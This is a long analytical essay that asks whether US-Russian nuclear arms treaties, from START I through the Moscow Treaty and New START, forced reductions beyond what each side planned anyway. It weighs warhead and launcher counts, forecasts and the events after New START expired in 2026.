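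In August 1999 Congress agreed to a compromise that let the president retire the four Tridents after certifying that this would not weaken deterrence, discourage Russian ratification, interfere with American war plans or prevent the United States from uploading warheads in an emergency. The Arms Control Association's *Compromise Reached on Trident Subs* (1999) notes that the rest of the force had to stay at START I levels. The Congressional Record shows that Kerrey proposed repeal again during the debate on the fiscal 2001 defence bill. Congress lifted the ban in its defence act for fiscal 2002.

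The treaties probably delayed cuts to the four Trident submarines for a time, because Congress protected the START I force level and made going below it conditional on START II. The four submarines had 96 missile tubes, and their missiles could carry up to 768 warheads.

But the delay was probably short. The navy had planned to retire the submarines by 2003, and in 2002 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would convert all four to carry conventional cruise missiles. They left the nuclear force before the navy had to pay for most of the new missiles and overhauls. The Peacekeepers are weaker evidence of a delay, because the Pentagon had planned to keep them until after 2003. Congress might also have protected these weapons for some other reason without a treaty to wait for.

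The ban also does not explain why the whole stockpile barely changed between 1994 and 2001. It protected missiles, submarines and bombers, but the Pentagon could still retire warheads in storage, which the United States kept mainly as a hedge against a hostile Russia.

### How a plan became the Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush promised during the 2000 election campaign to reduce American nuclear forces unilaterally, and as president he ordered the Pentagon to work out how far it could cut them. He announced the result on 13 November 2001, while Putin was visiting Washington. The United States would reduce its operationally deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Bush saw no need for a treaty, but offered to "write it down on a piece of paper".

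Putin said that Russia would try to respond in kind, and asked for a formal agreement with verification. Many experts expected Russia to have only 1,000 to 1,500 warheads by the end of the decade, so a treaty would bind the United States more than Russia. A month later Putin proposed 1,500 to 2,200 warheads for each side.

Talks began in January 2002. By then the Pentagon had disclosed that it would store many of the warheads it removed, and Russia asked for a treaty that required their destruction. The United States wanted at most an exchange of letters. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit on weapons, while Powell thought a binding text would help Putin against his critics in Russia. In February Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement would be legally binding. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official,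 testified the same month that it would be unwise to "set in stone the level and type of U.S. nuclear capabilities".

Bush sided with Powell in March, saying that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us". That month Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, insisted that any such agreement go to the Senate as a treaty. In early May Russia dropped its demand for START's counting rules. Bush announced the treaty on 13 May and signed it in Moscow on 24 May.

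The American number did not change during this process. In his letter submitting the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* to Bush, Powell wrote that it "codifies the deep reductions that you announced". Bush then told the Senate that he had preferred to make the cuts with Russia but that the United States had been "prepared to proceed unilaterally".

If the announced plan is the no-treaty path, B is 2,200 warheads at the end of 2012, L is also 2,200, and the required cut is zero. Bush is unlikely to have inflated the plan to trade part of it away, because he announced it before the talks started and did not want a treaty.

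Russia's proposed counting rules would have forced the United States to make deeper cuts than it planned. The rules counted the warheads that could be carried by submarines in overhaul, bombers assigned to conventional missions and missiles with empty warhead places, all of which the United States meant to keep. Bush's planned force would therefore have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. To meet a ceiling of 2,200, the United States would have had to eliminate launchers or bombers that could carry about 1,800 warheads. It rejected those terms and signed a treaty that fitted its plan.

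### Whether the signature made the plan harder to reverse

The ten-year plan was less settled than the announcement suggested. Bleek (2002), in *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*, reported that the administration had decided how to reach 3,800 warheads by 2007 but not how to go further. Officials said the remaining cuts would depend on the strategic situation in 2007 and on progress with missile defences and conventional weapons. If a later administration would have stopped at 3,800 without a treaty, the treaty's ceiling of 2,200 required an extra cut of 1,600 warheads.

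The Pentagon's resistance suggests that its officials expected the treaty to have some effect, since they would have had little reason to oppose it otherwise. American negotiators also asked for the right to exceed the limit on 45 days' notice. Russia did not agree, and the two sides settled on a right to withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice. A president who wanted more than 2,200 warheads in 2013 would have had to withdraw from or replace a treaty that the Senate had approved by 95 votes to none, or wait for it to expire.

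Either country could easily have waited to make its cuts, because the limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. There were no interim limits, so either could have had 5,000 warheads deployed in 2010 without breaking the treaty. An administration official told Bleek that, contrary to what some critics had concluded, a country could still violate it, because a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, for example by making it impossible to comply on time. That rule would prohibit a very large build-up just before the deadline, but it would still allow a country to keep a larger force for most of the decade or return to one on 1 January 2013.

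Stored warheads made it practical to return to higher deployments. By 2012 the United States expected to have 2,200 deployed warheads and another 2,400 in what it called a responsive capability. Asked why the country needed such a reserve, Bush replied, "Who knows what will happen 10 years from now?" The United States could redeploy some of the reserve within weeks or months, and all of it within three years. The treaty's three-month notice period might have delayed the first few hundred warheads, but technical work would have delayed the rest for much longer.

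Later American cuts suggest that the United States would have reduced its arsenal without the Moscow Treaty. In June 2004 the administration announced that it would cut the whole stockpile, including stored warheads, almost in half by 2012. No treaty limited that total, and the United States reached the goal in 2007, five years early. By 2010 it was also well below the treaty's limit of 2,200 deployed warheads, more than two years before the limit applied. The treaty therefore probably had little or no effect on the size of the American force, although it might have mattered if a president had wanted to stop at 3,800.

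## Applying the test to New START

New START provides better evidence than the earlier treaties because both countries declared every six months how many warheads their missiles were actually carrying. The first declarations give the counts for 5 February 2011, the day the treaty entered into force. The ceilings did not apply until 5 February 2018, so exceeding them before then did not break the treaty.

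Only estimates exist of the two countries' forces when New START was signed in April 2010. Kristensen (2010), who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, applied the treaty's counting rules to the existing arsenals and got about 1,740 Russian warheads and 1,650 American ones. Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, gives 566 deployed Russian launchers and 832 American ones at the start of 2010. The figures closest to the signing date for all launchers, including empty ones, come from START I's last count, in July 2009.

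| | Warheads (limit 1,550) | Deployed launchers (limit 700) | All launchers (limit 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | | | |
| Signing, April 2010 (estimates) | 1,740 (−190) | 566 (+134) | 809 (−9) |
| Entry into force, February 2011 | 1,537 (+13) | 521 (+179) | 865 (−65) |
| Russian peak, September 2016 | 1,796 (−246) | 508 (+192) | 847 (−47) |
| Deadline, February 2018 | 1,444 (+106) | 527 (+173) | 779 (+21) |
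| **United States** | | | |
| Signing, April 2010 (estimates) | 1,650 (−100) | 832 (−132) | 1,188 (−388) |
| Entry into force, February 2011 | 1,800 (−250) | 882 (−182) | 1,124 (−324) |
| Russian peak, September 2016 | 1,367 (+183) | 681 (+19) | 848 (−48) |
| Deadline, February 2018 | 1,350 (+200) | 652 (+48) | 800 (0) |

The number in brackets is the ceiling minus the count. It equals slack only if the country would have kept exactly the same force without the treaty.

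Russia was below the limit of 700 deployed launchers throughout, but above the limit of 800 for all launchers until mid-2017. The five dissenting senators of 2010 wrote that Russia was already below the launcher limits, but this was true only of the limit on deployed launchers. Podvig made the same mistake in March 2010, when he estimated that Russia had 603 launchers in total and already complied with the whole treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia would have to eliminate some inactive submarines and silos.

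Russia's warhead count was so close to the limit that small events could push it over or under. The count was 13 below the limit in February 2011, 16 above it that September, and 58 below it by March 2012. The last drop was mostly because a submarine with room for 64 warheads had gone in for an overhaul.

The warhead estimates for the time of signing are less reliable than the later counts. Kristensen acknowledged in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that his last estimate of Russian missile warheads before the first declaration was off by 122, so the apparent Russian drop from 1,740 to 1,537 may be partly an error. The American count was higher than he had expected because it included 144 bombers at one warhead each. Fewer than half of them had a nuclear mission, but the others still had equipment that made them count.

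### How the negotiators reached 700 and 800

Both governments opened with launcher limits that they could meet easily. In Geneva on 22 June 2009, Russia proposed 500 launchers and 1,675 warheads, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Mission Geneva, *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-II)* (2009). The United States had suggested 1,100 launchers, according to Watching America's *The Path to a Nuclear-Free World*, a translation of a Russian article from early 2010. The White House's *Joint Understanding* (2009), which Obama and Medvedev signed two weeks after the Geneva meeting, set a range of 500 to 1,100 for the launcher limit.

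A limit of 500 would have required very few cuts from Russia, since it had 521 deployed launchers in early 2011 and most analysts expected it to have fewer later. The United States would have had to give up more than 380. A limit of 1,100 would have let the United States keep every launcher it was using. The objection in the Russian article was that this would let the United States put more than 3,000 stored warheads back on its missiles. Russia could not do the same because, as Kristensen pointed out, its missiles already carried nearly as many warheads as they could hold.

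The article predicted a compromise at 700 to 800, and the negotiators used both numbers as limits. Having two limits suited the US Navy, which usually had two of its 14 missile submarines in long overhauls. Their 48 empty tubes counted towards the 800 but not the 700. The treaty also let the United States stop counting its B-1 bombers, which no longer carried nuclear weapons, and the four submarines it had converted to carry cruise missiles.

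The two sides were much closer on warheads, having agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675. They disagreed more about how to count bomber weapons. American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count the weapons assigned to each bomber, but Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

### Whose reductions they were

A week before New START was signed, Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms-control scholar, said in *U.S.-Russian Security Relations* (Arbatov and Perkovich, 2010) that the best argument for Russian ratification was that this was "a treaty about American reductions, not Russian reductions". Russia was retiring its old missiles anyway, and nothing in the treaty would stop it from introducing new ones. A year later, in *Gambit or Endgame*, Arbatov (2011) wrote that Russia's difficulty would be raising its forces to the treaty's ceilings.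 Yeltsin's ministers had made much the same case for START II.

The launcher figures support Arbatov. Between February 2011 and February 2018, the number of deployed American launchers fell from 882 to 652, while the Russian number rose from 521 to 527. But the United States gave up less than the fall in its launcher count suggests.

| American deployed launchers | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers | Total |
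|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 450 | 288 | 144 | 882 |
| Working launchers given up | −50 | −48 | 0 | −98 |
| Bombers with no nuclear mission | 0 | 0 | −84 | −84 |
| Temporarily out of use, February 2018 | 0 | −37 | −11 | −48 |
| February 2018 | 400 | 203 | 49 | 652 |

The navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines. That removed 56 tubes from the count of all launchers, and 48 from the deployed count because two submarines are normally in overhaul.

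The air force took the missiles out of 50 silos but destroyed neither the missiles nor the silos. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen 2018) describes the silos as "kept warm", meaning that crews could reload them if necessary. The air force also removed from the count the 100 silos that had been empty, some since 2005 and the rest since 2008. It planned to fill these with gravel, which New START allowed, whereas START I would have required it to blow them up or dig them out.

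The bombers changed least in practice. The air force removed the nuclear equipment from 41 B-52Hs, and from older B-52Gs that had already stopped flying. Yet about as many bombers had nuclear missions in 2018 as in 2011. *New START 2017* (Kristensen, 2017) calls most of the launchers the United States had removed "phantom" launchers, because they were retired but still counted under the treaty.

### Whether the United States would have cut anyway

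The 98 working launchers are the part of the American reduction that needs explaining. In May 2010 the administration sent the Senate a plan for up to 420 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. The total could reach 720, which was 20 over the treaty's limit. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mullen said they would decide later how to remove the extra 20, since the treaty gave them seven years to comply.

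In April 2014 the Pentagon decided on a force of 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, a total of 700. With empty launchers included, the numbers were 454, 280 and 66, a total of 800. Both totals exactly match New START's ceilings, so the force was almost certainly designed around them. The State Department said the limits were based on rigorous Pentagon analysis of what the country needed, but when congressional auditors asked for that analysis, officials could not produce the documents.

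The timing also suggests that the treaty caused these cuts. The air force did not start emptying the 50 silos until 2016, and the navy did not disable its first tube until after September 2016, more than five years after the treaty took effect. These American cuts came shortly before New START's deadline, whereas most of the Russian cuts under START I came well before that treaty's deadline, as one would expect if missiles were wearing out.

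Congress was reluctant to accept even this. Several members opposed a study of the environmental effects of eliminating silos because they feared it would make elimination easier. Several strongly supported keeping all 450 silos, even if some had to stand empty to meet the limit of 700. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend fiscal 2014 money on preparing for reductions, but not on making them. Without a treaty, a president who wanted to remove 50 missiles would have faced the same opposition and had a weaker argument for removing them.

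The Russian journalist Alexander Golts took the opposite view in *A Cold War Treaty* (2011), arguing that if Obama mainly wanted disarmament, he could have cut unilaterally, as George W. Bush had done. But the dispute over the silos makes it doubtful that Obama would have got as far that way. If the United States would otherwise have kept its 450 land-based missiles, 288 loaded submarine tubes and roughly 60 nuclear bombers, it would have had 798 working launchers. In that case, the ceiling of 700 required the cut of 98 that the United States made.

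The fall in American warheads is harder to interpret. The count dropped by 450, including 95 because of bombers that were no longer counted. About 50 more came off because the Pentagon decided to put a single warhead on every land-based missile. It announced that decision in a review published two days before the signing, and might have made it without a treaty.

In February 2018 the United States was 200 warheads below the limit, mostly because maintenance had reduced the number of deployed submarine missiles, rather than because of restraint. In September 2017 it had 212 of these missiles deployed, carrying 945 warheads, an average of about 4.5 each. At that average, the full set of 240 would have carried about 1,070. Adding one warhead for each of the 400 land-based missiles and 60 bombers gives 1,530, just under the limit.

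### The forecasts of Russian launchers

Golts started with about 600 Russian launchers. He expected Russia to retire 40 old missiles a year and build ten new ones, for a net loss of 30. Over seven years that makes

600 − (7 × 30) = 390

Russia had 527 in February 2018. The forecast was worse than this comparison suggests, because the official count for February 2011 was only 521. Starting from 521, the same method gives 311 for 2018, 216 fewer than Russia had.

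Others made similar predictions. Kristensen expected about 400 launchers by 2017, and Podvig expected 396 by about 2020. The Congressional Research Service projected about 400, according to the Arms Control Association. As late as 2015, the Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* predicted that the number would keep falling over the next three years. The 2009 Senate memo's forecast of perhaps fewer than 500 was closer than the predictions of about 400.

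Golts was wrong about both retirement and production. A comparison of Kristensen and Korda's (2019) figures for each missile type with Podvig's for early 2010 shows that Russia added roughly 115 Yars missiles, ten Topol-Ms and 48 missiles on three new submarines in nine years, or about 19 missiles a year. Over the same period it retired about 25 launchers a year, well below the 40 Golts expected. As with the forecasts of 1998, old missiles lasted longer than the pessimists had assumed, but this time Russia was also building more.

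These errors don't change the verdict that the limit of 700 required no cut from Russia, because even a generous estimate of the launchers Russia would have had without the treaty is below 700. In 2009 Podvig listed launchers that Russia might add or keep if the talks failed. They included about 30 unfuelled SS-19s in storage, new missiles for 45 empty SS-18 silos, and 32 launch tubes on two submarines that Russia would otherwise retire. Adding all of these to the 527 launchers Russia had in 2018 gives 634, which is 66 below the limit.

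The limit of 800 launchers did require a reduction, but Russia gave up little to meet it. In February 2011 Russia had 344 non-deployed launchers, many of them on submarines or in silos that it no longer used. Schneider (2016), in *The Russian Nuclear Weapons Buildup and the Future of the New START*, wrote that eliminating these should not have been painful and that the United States would have paid to dismantle the old submarines. Russia went from 865 launchers to 779 without reducing the number deployed.

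### Podvig's forecast of warheads

Podvig's answer differed from the Senate memo's. In 2009 he agreed that Russia was heading for about 400 launchers and 1,500 to 1,700 warheads over the next 10 to 15 years, but he thought arms control was part of the reason. Russian plans dated from the late 1990s and assumed that warhead numbers ought to fall, and he expected that assumption to weaken if the talks collapsed. Without a treaty, he thought, Russia would settle at about 2,400 to 2,500 warheads, close to its 2009 level.

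Podvig's two totals suggest that a treaty would remove 700 to 1,000 warheads. However, the higher total includes about 800 bomber weapons, which New START barely limits. Podvig also gave figures for missiles, so both forecasts can be converted to the treaty's count, which treats each of the 76 bombers as one warhead.

| Russian warheads by New START's rules | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
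| Land-based missiles | 500 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 740 | 870 |
| Bombers | 76 | 76 |
| **Total** | **1,316** | **1,746** |

The gap shrinks to 430. If Russia would have had 1,746 warheads without the treaty, the ceiling of 1,550 required it to cut 196. Its actual count was 1,444, so on the same assumption the treaty's effect was a reduction of about 300 warheads.

Russia's record partly fits both of Podvig's forecasts. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in early 2019 Russia had about 1,600 strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, and another 1,070 in storage. The 1,600 is in the middle of the range Podvig expected with a treaty, but the total of about 2,670 is above the range he expected without one. Russia seems to have kept enough missiles, bombers and warheads for the larger force he forecast while deploying the smaller one.

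### Why the Russian count rose and fell

Russia's warhead count reached a low of 1,400 in September 2013, climbed to 1,796 three years later and then dropped.

| | Warheads | Deployed launchers | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1,400 | 473 | 3.0 |
| September 2014 | 1,643 | 528 | 3.1 |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | 508 | 3.5 |
| March 2017 | 1,765 | 523 | 3.4 |
| September 2017 | 1,561 | 501 | 3.1 |
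| February 2018 | 1,444 | 527 | 2.7 |

The rise came mainly from replacing old missiles with new ones that carried more warheads. Russia was retiring single-warhead SS-25s and deploying the Yars, which can carry four. Replacing nine SS-25s with nine Yars can add 27 warheads without adding a launcher. Each new Borei submarine has 16 missiles that can hold six warheads each, so one boat can add 96. The third Borei reached its base on the Pacific coast in September 2016, the month of the peak. Russia also put off retiring its older multiple-warhead missiles.

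American observers disagreed about what would happen next. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thought it unlikely that Russia meant to comply. He saw a steady rise in warheads, no announced plans for reductions, and a government preparing for confrontation with the United States. He also calculated that retiring Russia's oldest submarines, the Delta IIIs, would not be enough. Each carried 48 warheads, so Russia would have needed to retire more than five to cut 246 warheads, and it had only two or three in operation.

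Kristensen answered such fears in *New START Data Shows Russian Warhead Increase Before Expected Decrease* by saying that the rise was temporary. He had no doubt that Russia would comply, and expected it to do so by retiring old submarines and missiles before the deadline.

Kristensen was right about the outcome. Russia's count of deployed warheads fell by 235 over the year to September 2017, to 1,561, with nearly all of the drop in the last six months. It fell by another 117 by the February 2018 deadline. Russia must have done more than retire launchers, because it had 19 more deployed launchers at the deadline than when the warhead count peaked.

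### A binding ceiling or missiles at the end of their lives

If the cuts came only from old missiles reaching the end of their service lives, warheads and launchers should have fallen together, as they did in Russia between March and September 2017. Russia's totals fell by 204 warheads and 22 launchers, or about nine warheads per launcher, which suggests that it was retiring heavily loaded missiles such as the SS-18. Stefanovich, in *Reaching the ceiling*, considered this one of two likely explanations, since these missiles had already had several life extensions. The other, the retirement of a Delta III submarine, fits the ratio less well because its missiles carry only three warheads each.

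Over the next five months, Russia gained 26 deployed launchers but lost 117 warheads. Retirement could explain this only if, between September and February, Russia had removed a group of heavily loaded missiles and brought a larger number of lightly loaded launchers into service. Russia much more likely took warheads off missiles that stayed in service. Kristensen (2018), in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*, came to this conclusion and called the removals evidence that the treaty limited deployed forces.

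This was a change in Russian practice. The first declarations, in 2011, had more or less confirmed that Russia normally loaded its missiles fully. The obvious reason to stop just before February 2018 was that the treaty's limits took effect that month, and no one has identified another reason.

A rough check is to estimate how many warheads Russia's missiles could have carried if fully loaded. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia had about 318 land-based missiles in early 2019, which could carry 1,138 warheads. Eight or nine of its ten missile submarines were probably in service and could carry another 590 to 660. About 50 bombers counted as deployed, and New START counts each as one warhead. The total is between 1,780 and 1,840, whereas Russia declared 1,420 for September 2018. The estimate includes roughly 500 deployed launchers, close to the 517 that Russia declared, so it is unlikely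 to include many missiles that did not exist.

The estimate is weakest in its assumption about how many warheads each missile normally carries, because Russia publishes no breakdown. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* assumed in 2011 that a Yars carried three warheads. If so, the full load falls by about 115, to between 1,660 and 1,730. If the Borei submarines' missiles had also never carried more than four, it falls by another 96, which lowers the bottom of the range to about 1,570. The full load exceeds the ceiling of 1,550 in every version, by anywhere from 20 warheads to 290.

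The treaty may have influenced even the retirements of 2017. Russia had kept other SS-18s well past their original service lives and still had about 46 in early 2019, so age alone did not force it to retire a particular missile in a particular year. The treaty's February 2018 deadline gave Russia a reason to keep its old missiles until 2017 and then remove them. If Russia did this, the treaty determined the date, and perhaps the number, of retirements that would have happened eventually. In 2017 American Air Force intelligence attributed the expected decline in Russian land-based missiles to arms control, ageing and lack of money together, without trying to separate their effects.

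The next table applies the formulas to February 2018. For Russia, the no-treaty path for warheads ranges from 1,570 to 1,840, which includes Podvig's forecast and the 2016 peak. For the United States, the no-treaty path is the February 2011 force, which probably overstates what the country would have kept.

| | No-treaty path | Ceiling | Slack | Actual | Treaty effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, warheads | 1,570 to 1,840 | 1,550 | −20 to −290 | 1,444 | 126 to 396 |
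| Russia, deployed launchers | 527 to 634 | 700 | 66 to 173 | 527 | 0 to 107 |
| Russia, all launchers | 865 | 800 | −65 | 779 | 86 |
| United States, warheads | 1,800 | 1,550 | −250 | 1,350 | 450 |
| United States, deployed launchers | 882 | 700 | −182 | 652 | 230 |
| United States, all launchers | 1,124 | 800 | −324 | 800 | 324 |

Arbatov was therefore right about launchers but only partly right about warheads. Russia was below the warhead ceiling when the treaty took effect, but the ceiling probably did constrain it by 2018. This would have been easy to miss in 2010, because the ceiling became binding only once Russia had new missiles that could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed.

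The case also counts against Gray's argument that treaty ceilings constrain countries only when relations are so good that the ceilings don't matter. Russia reduced its deployed warheads three years after seizing Crimea, when its UN ambassador was calling relations with Washington the worst since 1973. But the concession was limited, because Russia could store the warheads and keep the missiles they came from. This gave it the kind of reserve it had long complained about the United States having.

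## What treaties did besides cutting, and what followed New START's expiry

A ceiling above current force levels requires no cuts, but it can limit a later build-up. In November 2026, nine months after New START expired, Lewis (2026) proposed such a ceiling in *The 700 Club*. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed launchers, the New START limit. By Lewis's figures, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none would have to make cuts. The promise would make a difference only if one of them would otherwise exceed 700. Lewis thinks this could happen because China's build-up may push the United States, and then Russia, to expand.

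Supporters of arms treaties say that even a treaty whose ceilings require no cuts limits how many warheads a country can put back on its missiles, gives each side information about the other's forces, and lets both plan their own forces years ahead.

### Stopping a later build-up

To show that a ceiling prevented a build-up, we would need a government that wanted more weapons than the ceiling allowed and held back because of it. The United States came close to this in New START's last years. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to stay within the limits while the treaty lasted. In October 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to deploy more warheads, and in June 2024 a senior White House official, Pranay Vaddi, said the country might need more in the coming years. The Biden administration did not order an increase.

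But the United States also left part of its treaty allowance unused. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the last published American count, for March 2023, as 1,419 warheads, 131 below the limit. A government that badly wanted more warheads could have added those 131 first.

Greg Weaver, a former nuclear adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes the best case that the limits had begun to hold the United States back. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2026) argues that in 2010 a force large enough to deter Russia was also large enough to deal with China, but that this will stop being true if China reaches about 1,500 warheads by 2035, as the Pentagon forecast in 2022. He writes that without the limits, the United States could roughly double the warheads on its land-based missiles,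 reopen four tubes on each submarine and return 30 B-52 bombers to nuclear missions. Russia was meanwhile developing weapons that New START did not count, including the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik and the nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon.

If Weaver is right, American forces without New START would already have exceeded its ceiling, or would soon have done so. In that case the treaty did hold American forces down, though Weaver considers that harmful. Critics who accept this argument cannot also claim that New START merely recorded American plans, at least not for the same years.

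A related complaint is that the United States let its weapons age while Russia replaced its own. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, contrasts the American reductions with Putin's claim that Russia had modernised more than 85 percent of its strategic forces. But New START let both countries replace old missiles with new ones, and Trachtenberg notes that the Senate approved it on condition that the Obama administration renew the whole American force. The new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 percent more than planned. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute this to the contractor's poor performance and unrealistic forecasts of the programme's needs.

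### What inspections and data added

Before Russia suspended its participation, the two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,017 notifications of events such as the movement of a missile launcher. The inspections and notifications should have been most useful when a country was close to a limit. When Russia last declared its total, in September 2022, it had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

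In its report for 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale that year. But it could not determine whether Russia had complied with the warhead limit, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. So without inspectors, the United States could still rule out a large build-up using satellites and other intelligence, but it could no longer settle a difference of a few dozen warheads. A difference that small matters for judging compliance but hardly changes the military balance.

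Supporters also say that inspections prevent worst-case planning. This claim would be supported if American estimates of Russian forces rose after the data stopped and later turned out to be too high. The one published official estimate shows no such rise so far. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that Russia had about 2,600 strategic warheads. Kristensen and Korda had estimated about 2,670 for early 2019, when Russia was still supplying data. Secret plans may be more pessimistic, and the uncertainty will probably grow as Russia replaces the missiles that inspectors used to see. Kristensen and colleagues expect to become less confident in their own estimates for this reason.

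Weaver has a good objection. New START's supporters told the Senate in 2010 that American knowledge of Russian forces would erode without the treaty's inspections, but Russia stopped the inspections during the war in Ukraine, while the treaty was still in force. Relations were bad then, and the information would have been especially useful.

### Plans made years ahead

New weapons take a decade or more to develop, so a treaty can influence a force long after it expires. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed New START's levels. Weaver wants the limits gone but agrees about the American programme, which he calls "a rough replacement" of the New START force with newer equipment.

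A plan can also match a treaty because of cost. The navy is buying 12 Columbia-class submarines with 16 missile tubes each, or 192 in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The existing fleet can deploy up to 240 missiles. Weaver blames New START for part of this decline, because each new submarine carries four fewer missiles than the one it replaces. But each replacement would also have freed four places under the launcher ceiling, which the United States could have used by reopening four tubes on an older submarine. The decision to buy a smaller fleet was therefore probably due more to cost than to the treaty.

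### How many warheads each side could put back

The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each. About half could carry three, so fully loading those would add about 400 warheads.

American submarines have more room for extra warheads. Their 240 missiles could carry up to eight each, or 1,920 in total, and now carry about 970, leaving room for roughly 950 more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that at most 800 to 900 could be added, and thinks 400 to 500 is more realistic. A submarine with only fully loaded missiles can't launch a small number of warheads, and military planners want that option too.

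| | Warheads it could add | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slowly; refilling 50 empty silos as well would take several years |
| American submarines | 400–500, or 800–900 at most | Many months |
| American bombers | Several hundred | Days or weeks |
| Russian land-based missiles | 200–400 | Several years |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Hours or days |

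The range for Russia's land-based missiles reflects two estimates of how many warheads Russia could add to them. The Federation of American Scientists gives about 400. Kristensen and colleagues, who work there, give 200, estimating that the missiles carry about 892 warheads and could carry 1,092. They also repeat a 2023 calculation that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. That now looks too high. They count about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 810 in storage, so deploying every stored warhead would raise the deployed total by 45 percent.

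Excluding bombers, the United States could add up to 1,300 warheads and Russia up to 700. Russian critics of START II complained about this imbalance in the 1990s.

New START never restricted loading weapons onto bombers, the fastest kind of upload. It counted each bomber as one warhead, so either country could have loaded its bombers at any time without raising its treaty total. The main reason not to is that weapons on aircraft are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks than weapons in a bunker.

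The treaty's launcher limits removed some of the space for warheads on missiles. The United States closed 56 submarine tubes that could have held 448 warheads and emptied 50 silos that could have held up to 150, for a total of about 600. But the navy can reopen the tubes and the air force can refill the silos, so the limits delay adding those warheads by months or years.

Money is a minor obstacle. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on the submarine tubes, about $1.1 million for each of the 56, while American nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year. Time and skilled workers are scarcer, because each submarine has to return to port before crews can add warheads, and the people who would work on the land-based missiles are also needed for a modernisation programme that is already late.

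### From suspension to expiry

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would respect the treaty's central limits. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat said the halt included notices of missile tests. The United States withheld its own data in return.

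The suspension left the ceilings in place without inspections for three years. Russia apparently stayed close to the warhead limit throughout, even though it had told the United States almost nothing about its forces since 2022. That is some evidence that Russia did not need inspections to stay near the limit. It may have feared an American response, expected satellites to catch a large violation, or had no use for more warheads.

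In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. President Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his administration had not accepted it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one.

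American and Russian negotiators had also been talking. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither president had approved such a deal when the news site Axios reported on the talks.

Russia's foreign ministry first said it no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's terms. But within a week, on 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Putin's moratorium still applied, "but only while the United States does not exceed the outlined limits", as The Moscow Times reported in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits*.

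Accounts differ on how the United States answered Putin's offer. Kristensen and colleagues write that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected it and called New START a "bad deal". Lewis writes that Washington never formally answered. Both may be right if Yeaw's public statement was the only reply.

### What each side did after February 2026

The United States prepared to expand its forces but had not announced an increase by late November. General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the air force's nuclear command, had said in June 2025 that the air force could add warheads to missiles and bombers if ordered to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. Congress had specified that the $62 million for reopening submarine tubes was for work after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's expiry. That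 timing suggests the members who wanted the tubes reopened were waiting for the treaty's limits to lapse. It does not show that the navy wanted them reopened. The Federation of American Scientists expected significant opposition inside the government.

In March the Pentagon told Congress that it was reviewing how many strategic weapons the country needed. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) quotes Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, as saying that "people have asked about numbers". By August the review seemed to be moving away from a larger force. Citing NBC News, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the review would put less weight on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they land. That mission requires more warheads as China and Russia add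 targets, so Weaver's case for going above 1,550 would be much weaker if the Pentagon dropped it. Some in Congress objected. The review also favoured more options for using tactical weapons, which New START never limited.

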